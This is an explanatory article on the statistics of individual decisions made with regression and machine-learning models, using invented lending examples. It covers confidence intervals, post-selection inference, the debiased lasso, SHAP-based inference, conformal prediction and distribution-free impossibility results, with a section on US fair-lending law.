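# Machine-learning models and statistical inference about individual decisions: why it is hard and where it works

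## What does it take to test a claim about one decision?

Statistical inference means using limited data to draw conclusions about something the data do not show directly, and stating how far off those conclusions might be. A pollster, for example, asks a thousand voters and reports a share for the whole electorate, give or take three points. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts now use statistical models to make or guide decisions about individual people, and these decisions lead to narrower claims. A person refused a loan may argue that the bank overrated the risk, or that it lent to other people in the same position. Testing either claim requires defining the exact quantity in dispute (the target of inference), estimating it from data, and working out how much chance could have affected the estimate. Statisticians have long known how to do this for a regression with a few variables.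 Many institutions now prefer more flexible models, which often predict better, but the old calculations do not carry over to them.

### One applicant and four numbers

Consider a small lender with records of 500 past loans. (The lender and its figures are invented; the method is standard.) The lender fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns a person's recorded characteristics into a probability of default. The formula works on the log-odds scale: if p is the probability of default, the log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds can take any value, so the lender can add up contributions from different characteristics and never end up with a probability below 0 or above 1. The fitted formula is:

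score = −2.6 + 3.0 × (debt as a share of income) + 0.5 × (late payments last year) − 0.01 × (income in thousands of dollars)

Each of the four numbers is an estimate, computed from the 500 loans, of an unknown value for the whole population of borrowers. An applicant has debts worth 0.40 of income, one late payment and an income of $60,000. The score is −2.6 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −1.5, which converts to a default probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.18. The lender approves anyone below 0.20, so it approves this applicant.

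Another 500 loans from the same population would have produced four slightly different numbers and a different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a logistic regression, the lender can calculate it from a single sample. The variance of the estimated coefficients equals a fixed matrix, which depends on the information an average case contributes, divided by the number of cases (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*). The applicant's values determine how the uncertainty in the coefficients combines into uncertainty about the score. So the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of loans, and it tends to be larger for people with unusual combinations of characteristics.

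If the standard error of this applicant's score is 0.25, a 95% confidence interval for the score extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1.99 to −1.01. That corresponds to default probabilities from about 0.12 to 0.27, a range that includes the cut-off of 0.20.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. Across many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the fixed unknown quantity. Statisticians call this share coverage, and it is 95% only if the statistical model behind the calculation is right. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) corrects 25 misreadings, including misreadings of intervals and tests.

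Suppose the lender wants to claim only that people like this applicant default less than 20% of the time. A probability of 0.20 is −1.39 on the log-odds scale, so the applicant's score lies 0.11 below the cut-off, less than half a standard error. To test the claim, the analyst starts from the hypothesis that the correct score is exactly −1.39 and computes a p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis and the rest of the model hold, of an estimate at least as far from −1.39 as the one obtained. Here it is about 0.65, so a gap this large would be common if the hypothesis were true. The analyst also chooses a level in advance, which is the rate of false alarms she will tolerate, usually 5%, and rejects the hypothesis only when the p-value falls below it.

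Failing to reject does not show that the risk is 0.20, because the test may have had low power, or little chance of detecting a real difference. If the correct probability were 0.15, a test at the 5% level with this standard error would detect the difference from 0.20 only about 29% of the time. For an estimate of 0.18 to pass the cut-off, the lender would need about 9,300 loans, roughly nineteen times as many.

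None of this makes the approval a mistake, since the lender had a rule and applied it. But when an estimate is close to a cut-off, how uncertainty is handled can change the decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who would choose a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 0.05 or more. The fitted logistic regression gave a risk of 0.051, which favours a biopsy, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model's coefficients gave 0.047, which is below the person's threshold.

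### Testing for a difference between groups

A regression can also test whether the lender treats two groups differently. An auditor can fit one with the lender's refusals as the outcome and group membership as a variable. This regression has to be separate from the lender's own credit score, because *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows no protected characteristic except age as a variable in a score. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. The rule comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer lending.

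Suppose that loan officers at this lender can overrule the score, and that the auditor has 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. For simplicity, suppose too that all the applicants have the same debts, payment record and income. The officers refused 175 people in group A and 325 in group B. The coefficient on group B is the difference between the two log-odds of refusal, 0.82, with a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.03. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coefficient is zero is far below 0.001, so the auditor rejects that hypothesis at any ordinary significance level.

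The officers also looked at savings, which the file leaves out. They refused 10% of applicants who had savings and 40% of those who had none, whichever group the applicant came from. In group A, 750 applicants had savings, compared with 250 in group B. That gives 75 + 100 = 175 refusals in group A and 25 + 300 = 325 in group B, the same numbers as above. Once the auditor adds savings to the regression, the coefficient on group B drops to zero.

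The first regression was misspecified because it left out a characteristic that affected refusals and differed between the groups. A wrong mathematical form causes a similar error, for instance when the model fits a straight line but refusals jump above a certain level of debt. The standard error doesn't reveal either problem, since it measures only the variation from one sample to the next. With ten times as many applications, the auditor would have had a smaller standard error, but the estimate would still have been wrong. Controlling for a variable that closely tracks group membership, such as neighbourhood, can cause the opposite error by hiding a real difference in treatment.

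### Learned models

A learned model, like the lender's formula, turns recorded characteristics into a score, but an algorithm determines most of its form by searching for whatever best predicts past outcomes. A random forest averages hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the characteristics. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the characteristics through layers of weighted sums, often with millions of weights. "Model" can mean either the deployed model, which is the fixed function that scores applicants today, or the training procedure that produced it. The same procedure would have produced a different function with another sample, or just another random seed. A learned model usually has no single coefficient for late payments to put a confidence interval around, and the textbook standard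 error assumes that the analyst fixed the model's form before looking at the data.

### Four targets

A claim about a decision on a loan application could concern the applicant's chance of default, how the lender's current formula behaves, the other formulas the lender might have ended up with, or how the lender treats other people in the same position. These are four targets of inference, and evidence about one can be nearly useless for testing a claim about another.

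Nobody can observe an applicant's own chance of default, which seems the natural target for a test, because the loan happens once and ends in default or repayment. In one possible world, everyone with this applicant's recorded characteristics has a chance of exactly 0.18. In another, 18% of them are certain to default and the other 82% are certain to repay, but nothing in their files distinguishes the two groups. In either world, applicants drawn at random would produce about 18 defaults in every hundred, in no pattern, so an analyst could not tell the worlds apart however many such records she had. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that nobody can determine from outcomes alone whether the underlying probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie somewhere in between.

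The lender's records do provide evidence about the average. Imrey and Dawid (2015) explain in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that a group's risk is the mean of its members' individual risks, and that one member's outcome cannot establish that member's risk. The 0.18 estimate and its interval, from 0.12 to 0.27, therefore refer to the default rate among everyone who shares the applicant's recorded characteristics.

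Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, criticizes an argument from the debate over violence-risk scores. Hart and colleagues imagined a card player who wins 75% of deals and computed a 95% interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid answers that the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, and that no interval usefully describes this.

Even the average depends on what the file records. In one of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's failure rate on other exams is a reasonable estimate of his risk of failing, and so is other students' failure rate on the statistics exam, but the two will usually differ. Adding more detail does not obviously help, because the group of people who match the description shrinks until only one is left.

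Dawid's most promising route is to fix the information first and then judge forecasts against outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance. A good forecaster should also be calibrated on any subset of cases that someone could pick out in advance using the agreed information. Dawid shows that if two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every such check, their probabilities must converge in the long run. This gives "the risk given debts, payment record and income" a definite meaning. Adding savings to the file changes the target and perhaps the number, but neither figure is an error.

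The behaviour of the deployed model is easier to establish. With one more late payment, this applicant would score −1.0, a probability of 0.27, and the lender would refuse them under its rule. That statement has no standard error, and it would be true even if the formula predicted defaults poorly. The difficulty for an outsider is getting access to the model. Dwork and colleagues distinguish auditors who see only case records from those who also see the model's prediction for each case, those who can submit their own cases, and those who can read the code. They argue from their proofs that auditors of risk scores should at least be able to submit cases, because past predictions alone are not enough.

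An applicant might also want to know whether the decision depended on the particular 500 loans that the lender happened to hold. That is a question about the training procedure. For a correctly specified regression, the standard error of 0.25 estimates how much the score would vary if the model were refitted to other samples of 500 loans. It also estimates how far the score may be from the correct one, because the refitted scores scatter around the correct value. With a learned model, low variation between samples doesn't establish that the score is accurate, because the procedure may give nearly the same wrong score every time.

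A model's estimate for one person may also be badly unstable. Riley and colleagues show simulations of a lasso regression, which shrinks coefficients and drops some of them, with one genuine predictor and ten irrelevant ones. In the smaller samples, the estimates for a single person could span almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The instability can also differ between groups. For a kidney-injury model developed on 795 patients, the sample-size paper by Riley and colleagues reports that the average width of a person's 95% interval was 0.13 for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients and 0.35 for Asian patients.

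Whether a lender treats comparable people alike depends on how it acts towards several people, so accurate scores do not settle it. A lender could predict default badly but apply the same formula to everyone, or predict well for everyone while its officers overrule approvals only for group B. The hard part is deciding who is comparable. In the savings example, the whole result depended on whether two applicants with equal incomes and unequal savings belong in the same comparison.

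### Two legal theories

US law has two main theories of discrimination, and they call for different evidence. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected characteristic, and proving it usually involves working out what the decision would have been if only that characteristic had been different. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes the steps in an employment case: the plaintiff shows a disproportionate gap in selection rates, the employer may offer a business justification, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer as well. The claim against the lender is disparate treatment if its officers refuse people in group B whose files match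 those of approved people in group A, and disparate impact if they apply the savings rule evenly and so refuse 32.5% of one group and 17.5% of the other.

The second theory, disparate impact, is now in dispute for credit. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law that Regulation B implements, allows them. The CFPB rule, in force since July 21, 2026 according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's older name for disparate impact. A lender can still break the rule by deliberately using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has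 also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit to block the CFPB's changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. While the rule stands, a person refused a car loan has to rely mainly on disparate treatment under the federal credit law, but a person refused a mortgage can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing finance.

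## Why do ordinary standard errors fail when the data choose the model?

The lender in the example had four numbers to estimate, and the auditor knew which comparison she wanted before she opened the file. Real loan files hold dozens or hundreds of characteristics, and an algorithm usually chooses which ones go into the formula. It makes that choice from the same loans that are later used to calculate the standard errors. The textbook standard error ignores the role of chance in that choice, so intervals built on it can be far too narrow or centred in the wrong place. The formula may still predict well, because good forecasts don't depend on a valid standard error.

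### Picking the strongest variable

Suppose a lender has 20 candidate variables, none of them related to default. An analyst who picks one in advance and tests it at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she instead tests the one most strongly associated with default in the data, she gets a false alarm whenever any of the 20 is significant at that level. If the variables are independent, the chance that none is significant is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so her false-alarm rate is about 64%. The strongest of the 20 will typically be about 2.1 standard errors from zero, beyond the 1.96 that a 5% test requires. The standard error for each variable is correct, but she is judging the largest of 20 draws as if it were a single draw.

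How badly ordinary standard errors fail depends on how strong the real effects are. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 data sets for each of several cases and computed ordinary 90% intervals. With no real signal, the interval for the best-looking of several candidates contained the correct value 0.85% of the time. The interval for the average outcome in one region of a regression tree, whose boundaries were chosen using the data, contained the correct value 36% of the time. With a strong signal, coverage was about 89% and 91% respectively, because the selection then gave the same result almost every time.

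Selection also changes what a coefficient means. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a regression that predicts purchases of a gadget from age. Younger people might be less likely to buy overall but more likely to buy than older people with the same income. Each version of the model has its own correct coefficient for age, and with 20 variables there are more than ten million coefficients across all possible models. Similarly, in the auditor's example, the coefficient on group B was 0.82 without savings in the model and zero with it. An algorithm that drops savings from her regression changes the quantity she is estimating, and a correction for chance won't recover the original one.

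Berk and colleagues count much ordinary practice as model selection, including comparing models by cross-validation, adding a term after looking at a plot of the errors, and deciding late in a project that a variable isn't worth the cost of collecting.

### Shrinking the coefficients

The lasso shrinks coefficients and drops variables by means of a penalty. For a linear regression with n cases, it finds the coefficients θ that minimise

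(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The number λ sets how heavily the lasso penalizes large coefficients. The penalty often improves prediction when the data include many variables, because small, noisy coefficients can add more error than they remove. If the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by λ and drops the variable if its estimate would pass zero.

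In an invented example, a coefficient's correct value is 0.50, its ordinary standard error is 0.10 and λ is 0.20. The lasso's estimates scatter around 0.30, so an analyst who reports the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × 0.10 will have a "95%" interval that contains 0.50 in about 48% of samples. More data does not solve this, because the bias never becomes small compared with the standard error. The usual theory sets λ in proportion to √((log p)/n), where p is the number of variables and n is the sample size, and the standard error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

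### Tuning and flexible fitting

The analyst also has to choose λ, usually by cross-validation. This means fitting the model on part of the data, measuring its errors on the rest, rotating the parts, and keeping the λ with the lowest error. Early stopping similarly halts the training of boosted trees and neural networks when the error on held-out cases stops improving. Both methods use the outcomes to choose the final model, and a standard error for a fixed model doesn't account for that choice.

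Picking the setting with the lowest measured error also tends to make the reported error rate too low. Suppose ten settings all have a true error rate of 20%, and the analyst tests each on the same 400 held-out loans. Each measured rate has a standard error of two percentage points, and if the ten were independent, the lowest would average about 17%. In practice the models make many of the same mistakes, so the gap is smaller, but it still makes the lender's model look more accurate than it is. An unbiased estimate requires a separate batch of loans not used in the tuning.

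Flexible fitting causes problems for ordinary standard errors even when nobody drops a variable. Suppose an analyst estimates an applicant's default risk by averaging the outcomes of past borrowers whose characteristics lie within a distance h of the applicant's. A small h leaves few borrowers and a noisy average, while a large h includes people unlike the applicant, which biases the average. If risk varies smoothly, the squared bias grows like h⁴ and the variance falls like 1/(n × h^d), where d is the number of characteristics. The most accurate h minimises their sum, and at that h the squared bias equals d/4 times the variance.

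With one characteristic, the bias is then half a standard error, and a nominal 95% interval covers the correct risk about 92% of the time. With ten characteristics, the bias is about 1.6 standard errors and coverage falls to about 65%. The ratio of bias to standard error doesn't depend on the sample size, so a larger sample gives narrower intervals that miss just as often. Boosted trees and neural networks have no single h, but tuning them for accuracy makes a similar trade-off between bias and variance. Methods that give valid intervals for some learned models have to deal with this bias.

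### Ten samples from one population

A simulation of mortgage lending shows how unstable a selected list of variables can be. The researchers started with real mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. Those records include whether the lender approved the loan but not whether the borrower later defaulted, so the researchers had to simulate the defaults. They imputed default probabilities from the approvals, matched them to realistic overall default rates, and assumed that race had no direct effect on default. The results are therefore evidence about the lasso, not about who defaulted in Boston.

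The researchers drew ten training samples of 2,000 borrowers each from this artificial population. Each borrower had about fifty characteristics, and coding the categories as yes-or-no indicators turned these into more than eighty variables. To each sample, the researchers fitted a logistic lasso, which adds the same penalty to a logistic regression. A few variables appeared in every model, but most appeared in some models and not others, with little discernible pattern. Yet the distribution of predicted default risks across white, Black and Hispanic borrowers changed little from one model to another, and these predictions determined the price of a loan.

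This happens because many characteristics in a credit file carry overlapping information. When two variables are closely correlated, the lasso often needs only one, and chance variation in the sample determines which. A plaintiff therefore learns little about why one group received higher prices from seeing that the model included a particular variable. Likewise, a lender cannot argue that neighbourhood is irrelevant to its risk predictions just because the lasso dropped it, since other variables may carry the same information. The ten models can also disagree about particular applicants even though their group distributions are similar.

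### What an importance score measures

A variable's presence in the model does not by itself show that the variable matters. Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, points out that a non-zero lasso coefficient comes with no measure of its statistical significance. The importance scores that analysts use when a model has no coefficients also lack such a measure.

The most popular scores come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP, the best-known version, starts from an average prediction, adds a person's characteristics to the model one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then averages those changes over every possible order. The lender's formula just adds up contributions, with 0.5 added to the score for each late payment. If the average borrower has 0.4 late payments, an applicant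 with one therefore gets a SHAP value of 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. This value correctly describes the formula, but it would be the same if late payments had no connection with default and the 0.5 had arisen by chance in the 500 loans.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, distinguish scores that explain a fitted model from scores that concern the process that generated the data. An analyst can test hypotheses about that process, but not by simply putting a fitted model into the SHAP formula and averaging the results. The model's errors bias the average unless they shrink faster than 1/√n, a rate that flexible methods don't reach. The paper's correction terms cancel the leading part of this bias, which gives valid confidence intervals in large samples for a variable's mean squared or mean absolute SHAP value.

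Their method assumes, roughly, that a mixture of one person's values for some characteristics and another person's values for the rest could occur in the population. Mixtures of credit files often violate this assumption, for example by pairing a 20-year-old's age with someone else's 30-year credit history.

A significance test on Shapley values may concern only the fitted model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes tests that use Shapley values computed for new individuals, and notes that the results hold for the model as trained and do not account for the uncertainty from training it. Such tests suit an auditor who wants to know what a deployed model relies on among current applicants, but a claim that a variable predicts default would also need to account for the training uncertainty.

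### Why nobody can simply compute the right standard error

An analyst cannot reliably measure the extra uncertainty by redrawing samples from her own data many times, rerunning the whole selection on each, and seeing how much the final estimate varies. *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2006) examined a more general version of this idea and found that the distribution of an estimate, given the selected model, cannot be estimated accurately.

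Their set-up closely matches the auditor's problem. Group membership always stays in the regression, and the data determine whether a control variable such as savings stays too. If savings has a large effect on refusals, the procedure keeps it nearly every time, and the ordinary standard error is about right. If it has no effect, dropping it does no harm. If the effect is somewhere in between, the procedure keeps savings in some samples and drops it in others, so the estimated group difference switches between two values. How often it switches depends on the exact size of the savings effect, which can't be determined precisely from the sample.

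Leeb and Pötscher prove that no method can estimate the resulting distribution reliably for every possible strength of effect. A method may become accurate for any fixed strength as the sample grows, but at every large sample size n there are strengths for which it has a real chance of being wrong by more than a fixed amount. The data can't rule those strengths out because they can differ by only about a standard error, which is of order 1/√n. The result covers resampling methods, many standard rules for selecting a model, and linear predictions such as an applicant's score. A companion paper, *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), proves the same for the distribution averaged over all the models the data might have chosen.

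It is still possible to get a valid interval without estimating that distribution, and statisticians have several ways of doing so.

### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, in which the analyst chooses the model on one part of the data, then fits and tests it on the other. She can search the first part however she likes, including by eye, because the second part plays no role in her choices. Ordinary software then gives valid results.

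Splitting the sample leaves less data for each step. If the lender uses 250 of its 500 loans to choose variables and the other 250 to estimate the model, the standard error grows by a factor of √2. For the applicant with an estimated default risk of 0.18, the standard error of the score would rise from 0.25 to about 0.35, and the 95% interval for the risk would widen from 0.12–0.27 to about 0.10–0.31. The choice of variables also gets worse, because it rests on only 250 loans. A different random split could also lead to different variables and a different p-value, so in a dispute both sides would want to fix the split before anyone sees the results.

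Small groups are also a problem. Neufeld and colleagues found that a region of a regression tree could end up with no held-out cases, which makes the interval infinitely wide. Smith tried a repeated-splitting method on a data set with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements and judged its intervals far too conservative.

Splitting the data also does not fix a missing control. If the auditor drops savings based on the first half, the second half gives a valid interval for the group difference without controlling for savings, which is the misleading number from before.

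### Allowing for the search

Berk and colleagues keep all the data and widen the intervals instead. Their intervals are built to hold at once for every coefficient in every model the analyst could have chosen, so they remain valid even if she can't say how she chose. This strong guarantee makes the intervals wide. With 20 uncorrelated variables and a known noise level, the multiplier of 1.96 in a 95% interval becomes about 3.0. Correlated variables push it higher, though it stays below about 5.6. As the number of variables p grows, the multiplier can grow as slowly as √(log p) or as fast as √p. Berk and colleagues could compute it accurately by simulation only up to about 20 variables, with looser bounds beyond that. Their theory also assumes normally distributed errors of equal variance, which a yes-or-no outcome such as default does not have.

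Conditional selective inference accounts exactly for the selection rule. It measures how surprising a result is among only the data sets that would have led to the same choice. Suppose the strongest of an analyst's 20 variables has an estimate 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the runner-up's is 2.1 away. The ordinary p-value for the strongest is 0.02. But she tests that variable only because it beat 2.1, and the adjusted p-value is 0.60, the probability that an irrelevant variable that beats 2.1 also reaches 2.3. If the strongest were at 4.0, the adjusted p-value would be about 0.002, so a clear winner remains significant.

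When the choice between models is close, these intervals become extremely wide, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the intervals' average width can be infinite. The analyst also has to state the selection rule precisely, and someone has to work out the mathematics for that rule. Recent papers cover more rules. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) gives intervals and p-values for the family of models that includes logistic regression. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, provide an exact test for variables picked by a Shapley-type score that accounts for the cross-validation used to tune the model. The test requires normally distributed noise of known variance and a model built from curves fixed before the analyst sees the outcomes,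 so it doesn't cover loan defaults.

Adding random noise to the data at the selection stage can help because it leaves more information for the test. In simulations with 200 cases and 20 variables, Neufeld and colleagues found that this approach gave narrower intervals than splitting for the same quality of selection. But its guarantee requires a known noise level, which splitting doesn't need. A related method, data thinning, divides each outcome into two independent parts, which is impossible for a single yes-or-no outcome.

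Researchers disagree somewhat about what these methods should guarantee. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate had a real effect and the others had none. A standard correction for multiple comparisons gave 90% intervals that covered the chosen candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when noise had put the wrong candidate first. Neufeld and colleagues argue that intervals should be reliable in that case too, because that is when the analyst has made a mistake. They accept that this stricter standard can leave a test with almost no power, and that the overall guarantee may then be the more realistic aim.

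### Undoing the shrinkage

The debiased lasso corrects the penalty's bias without choosing a smaller model. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, start from the lasso estimate θ̂ and compute

θ̂ᵘ = θ̂ + (1/n) M Xᵀ(y − Xθ̂)

X is the table of characteristics, y is the list of outcomes, and y − Xθ̂ is the part of the outcomes that the lasso does not explain. If the lasso has shrunk a coefficient too far, this part will still be correlated with that variable, and the added term adds back the amount removed by the excess shrinkage. The matrix M adjusts for correlation among the variables. When they are uncorrelated and on the same scale, M can be the identity matrix and the formula gives the ordinary regression estimate, so in the earlier example the estimates would centre on 0.50 again.

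The corrected estimate is approximately normal, so the 95% interval for coefficient i is θ̂ᵘᵢ ± 1.96 σ√(Qᵢᵢ/n), where σ is the noise level and Q = M(XᵀX/n)Mᵀ. The method works even when there are more variables than cases and ordinary regression has no unique solution.

The main condition is sparsity, which means that only a few variables have real effects. Their number, s₀, has to be small compared with √n/log p. That ratio is about 6 for 500 loans and 50 variables, but it is only a rough guide for one sample because the condition describes how s₀ may grow. In *Debiasing the Lasso*, Javanmard and Montanari (2015) relaxed the limit to roughly n/(log p)², about 33 in the same example, for variables that follow a joint normal distribution whose correlations the analyst knows or can estimate well. Their proof doesn't cover credit files, which are full of counts and yes-or-no entries. Even the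 relaxed condition can fail if default depends slightly on nearly everything in the file. The lasso is a poor way to detect this because it tends to drop variables with small effects.

In Smith's partial replication, the 95% intervals covered the correct coefficients about 96% to 97% of the time. The tests used 1,000 cases and 600 variables, of which 10 or 30 had real effects, with 20 runs per setting. The conditions were favourable because the true relationship was linear, the variables were only weakly correlated, and there were enough cases for ordinary regression to run. With 30 small effects, the debiased lasso detected 70% of them, and a closely related estimator detected 82%.

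The same correction can produce an interval for one person's score, which is a weighted sum of the coefficients. According to *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026), the length of such an interval in a linear regression is of the order of

σ × (‖ξ‖/√n + ‖ξₖ‖ × k log p/n)

where ξ is the list of the person's characteristics, ‖ξ‖ is its overall size, k is the largest number of real effects that the analyst allows for, and ‖ξₖ‖ is the size of the person's k largest values. Extreme values make the interval longer, as in an ordinary regression, and so does allowing for more real effects.

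*Inference for the Case Probability in High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2020) constructs intervals for one person's probability of a yes-or-no outcome and applies them to patients' risks of high blood pressure. *Repro Samples Method for High-dimensional Logistic Model* (2024) extends such inference to a whole group of people at once. This matters because a lender that computes a separate 95% interval for each of 1,000 applicants should expect about 50 of the intervals to miss the applicant's true probability, even if every assumption holds.

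## What can be guaranteed about one person without assumptions about the data?

The intervals described so far for one person's score or probability depend on assumptions that a lender cannot fully check, such as that the logistic formula is correct or that only a few characteristics matter. Distribution-free methods drop these assumptions and usually require only that the cases come independently from the same source. They work well for predicting what will happen to a new person, as long as the guarantee is an average over many people, but not for estimating a person's own probability of default when every file is different. That limit is mathematical, so more data or a better algorithm won't remove it.

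### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the predictions of any model, including one that nobody can analyse. Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. Suppose a lender wants to predict an applicant's income a year from now, and has records of 599 past borrowers whose later incomes it knows. The lender fits a model to 500 of them and uses it to predict the incomes of the other 99, the calibration cases. It records the size of each error and takes the 90th smallest, say $9,000. If the model predicts $60,000 for a new applicant, the 90% prediction interval runs from $51,000 to $69,000.

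The argument for the 90% does not depend on a theory of how incomes arise. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, the model's error for this applicant is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. Ties can only raise the chance. The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases would not change the probability of any result. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable.

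With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the lender takes the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases and a 95% interval at least 19. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, so the interval must be infinite.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the guarantee for any model and any measure of how badly a prediction fits. A poor model makes the intervals wide, but they still have the guaranteed coverage. The measure of fit also affects their width. If the lender divides each error by an estimate of how hard that person's income is to predict, the intervals can be narrow for civil servants and wide for the self-employed.

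The 90% is also an average over possible draws of the calibration cases. With 99 cases, the share of future applicants that the intervals cover varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999, the standard deviation is about one point, and a lender that wants to be 95% sure of covering at least 90% of its future applicants can raise its target to about 91.5%.

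Exchangeability often fails in practice. A lender usually learns outcomes only for the people it lent to, but new applicants may include many like those it refused. A recession can make next year's errors larger than last year's. Repeated measurements on the same people can also violate exchangeability. Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, work with mobile-health trials in which each participant contributes many measurements, and they can guarantee only the target coverage minus a gap that depends on how far the data depart from exchangeability. The guarantee also no longer holds if the lender uses the calibration cases to choose the better of two models and then sets the margin from the same cases, for the same reason that tuning a model on a set of cases makes its error rate on them look too low.

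### Groups and exact profiles

A method with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) uses this example to argue that both groups could object to the 5% figure. The remedy is to set each group's margin using only that group's calibration errors. The proof still holds because a new man's error is exchangeable with the errors of the other men. The lender has to fix the groups without looking at the calibration cases, and each group needs enough of them. A lender that used these margins to decide on loans would be treating sex as an input, which Regulation B forbids in a credit score. An auditor who only measures how well the predictions work for each sex doesn't face that problem.

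A guarantee for groups cannot usefully be extended to each exact profile, meaning one complete set of recorded characteristics, when profiles never repeat, as with characteristics measured on a continuous scale. Vovk (2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that if a method covers 90% of outcomes at practically every such profile, in every possible population, its intervals for a numerical outcome are infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

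Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the lender has 500 records and is interested in one exact profile. Imagine a second population that is the same as the first, except that one person in a million has exactly this profile and an income of $50 million. Only about one in 2,000 samples of 500 people would include such a person, so the lender's data would nearly always look the same in both populations. In the second population, however, everyone with this profile earns $50 million, so the method's interval has to contain $50 million at least 90% of the time. It therefore has to contain $50 million almost as often in the first population. The same argument works for $5 or any other income.

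The result holds even for populations in which incomes vary smoothly with the characteristics, so a method with this guarantee cannot give reasonable intervals there either. It does no better than a method that ignores the data and returns every possible income 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%.

Lei and Wasserman's compromise is to divide the profiles into small regions and guarantee coverage within each. This works in finite samples without assumptions, because the data can contain many people from the same region. Under conditions on how smoothly the outcomes vary, the coverage at each exact profile also approaches the target as the sample grows. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other approaches that have improved coverage at individual profiles in practice, such as weighting some calibration cases more than others or estimating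 the whole distribution of outcomes at each profile, but the impossibility result still applies to them.

### Predicting a yes-or-no outcome

A default either happens or doesn't, so conformal prediction returns a list of possible outcomes instead of an interval. The list can be "repays", "defaults", "either" or, occasionally, nothing. Suppose every applicant has a default probability of 0.18. The list "repays" is then right for 82% of them. To be right for 90%, the lender has to return "either" for at least 44% of applicants, even if it knows the probability exactly. At a target of 80%, it can return "repays" for everyone, which is valid but doesn't help decide who gets a loan.

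The lender can ask for 90% coverage separately among people who will default and people who will repay. Vovk shows that conformal prediction can deliver this, which gives some control over both kinds of mistake. But if nothing in the files distinguishes the two groups, at least 80% of the lists must be "either". The lists are uninformative because the outcome is uncertain, and a better model can help only if the files contain more information. In this situation, the lender needs the probability of default, with an interval around it.

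### Barber's theorem

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether a distribution-free method could provide such an interval for the default rate among people with exactly the applicant's profile. For any population, if one draws a sample and then a new person at random, the interval must contain that person's default probability at least 90% of the time. This requirement is modest because the interval can fail for particular profiles as long as it succeeds often enough on average.

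Barber proved that, when profiles never repeat, any method that meets this requirement also produces intervals that contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. If everyone's probability of default is 0.5, we would hope for an interval like 0.49 to 0.51 after a million loans. But that interval contains neither 0 nor 1, so the method can return one like it at most 10% of the time.

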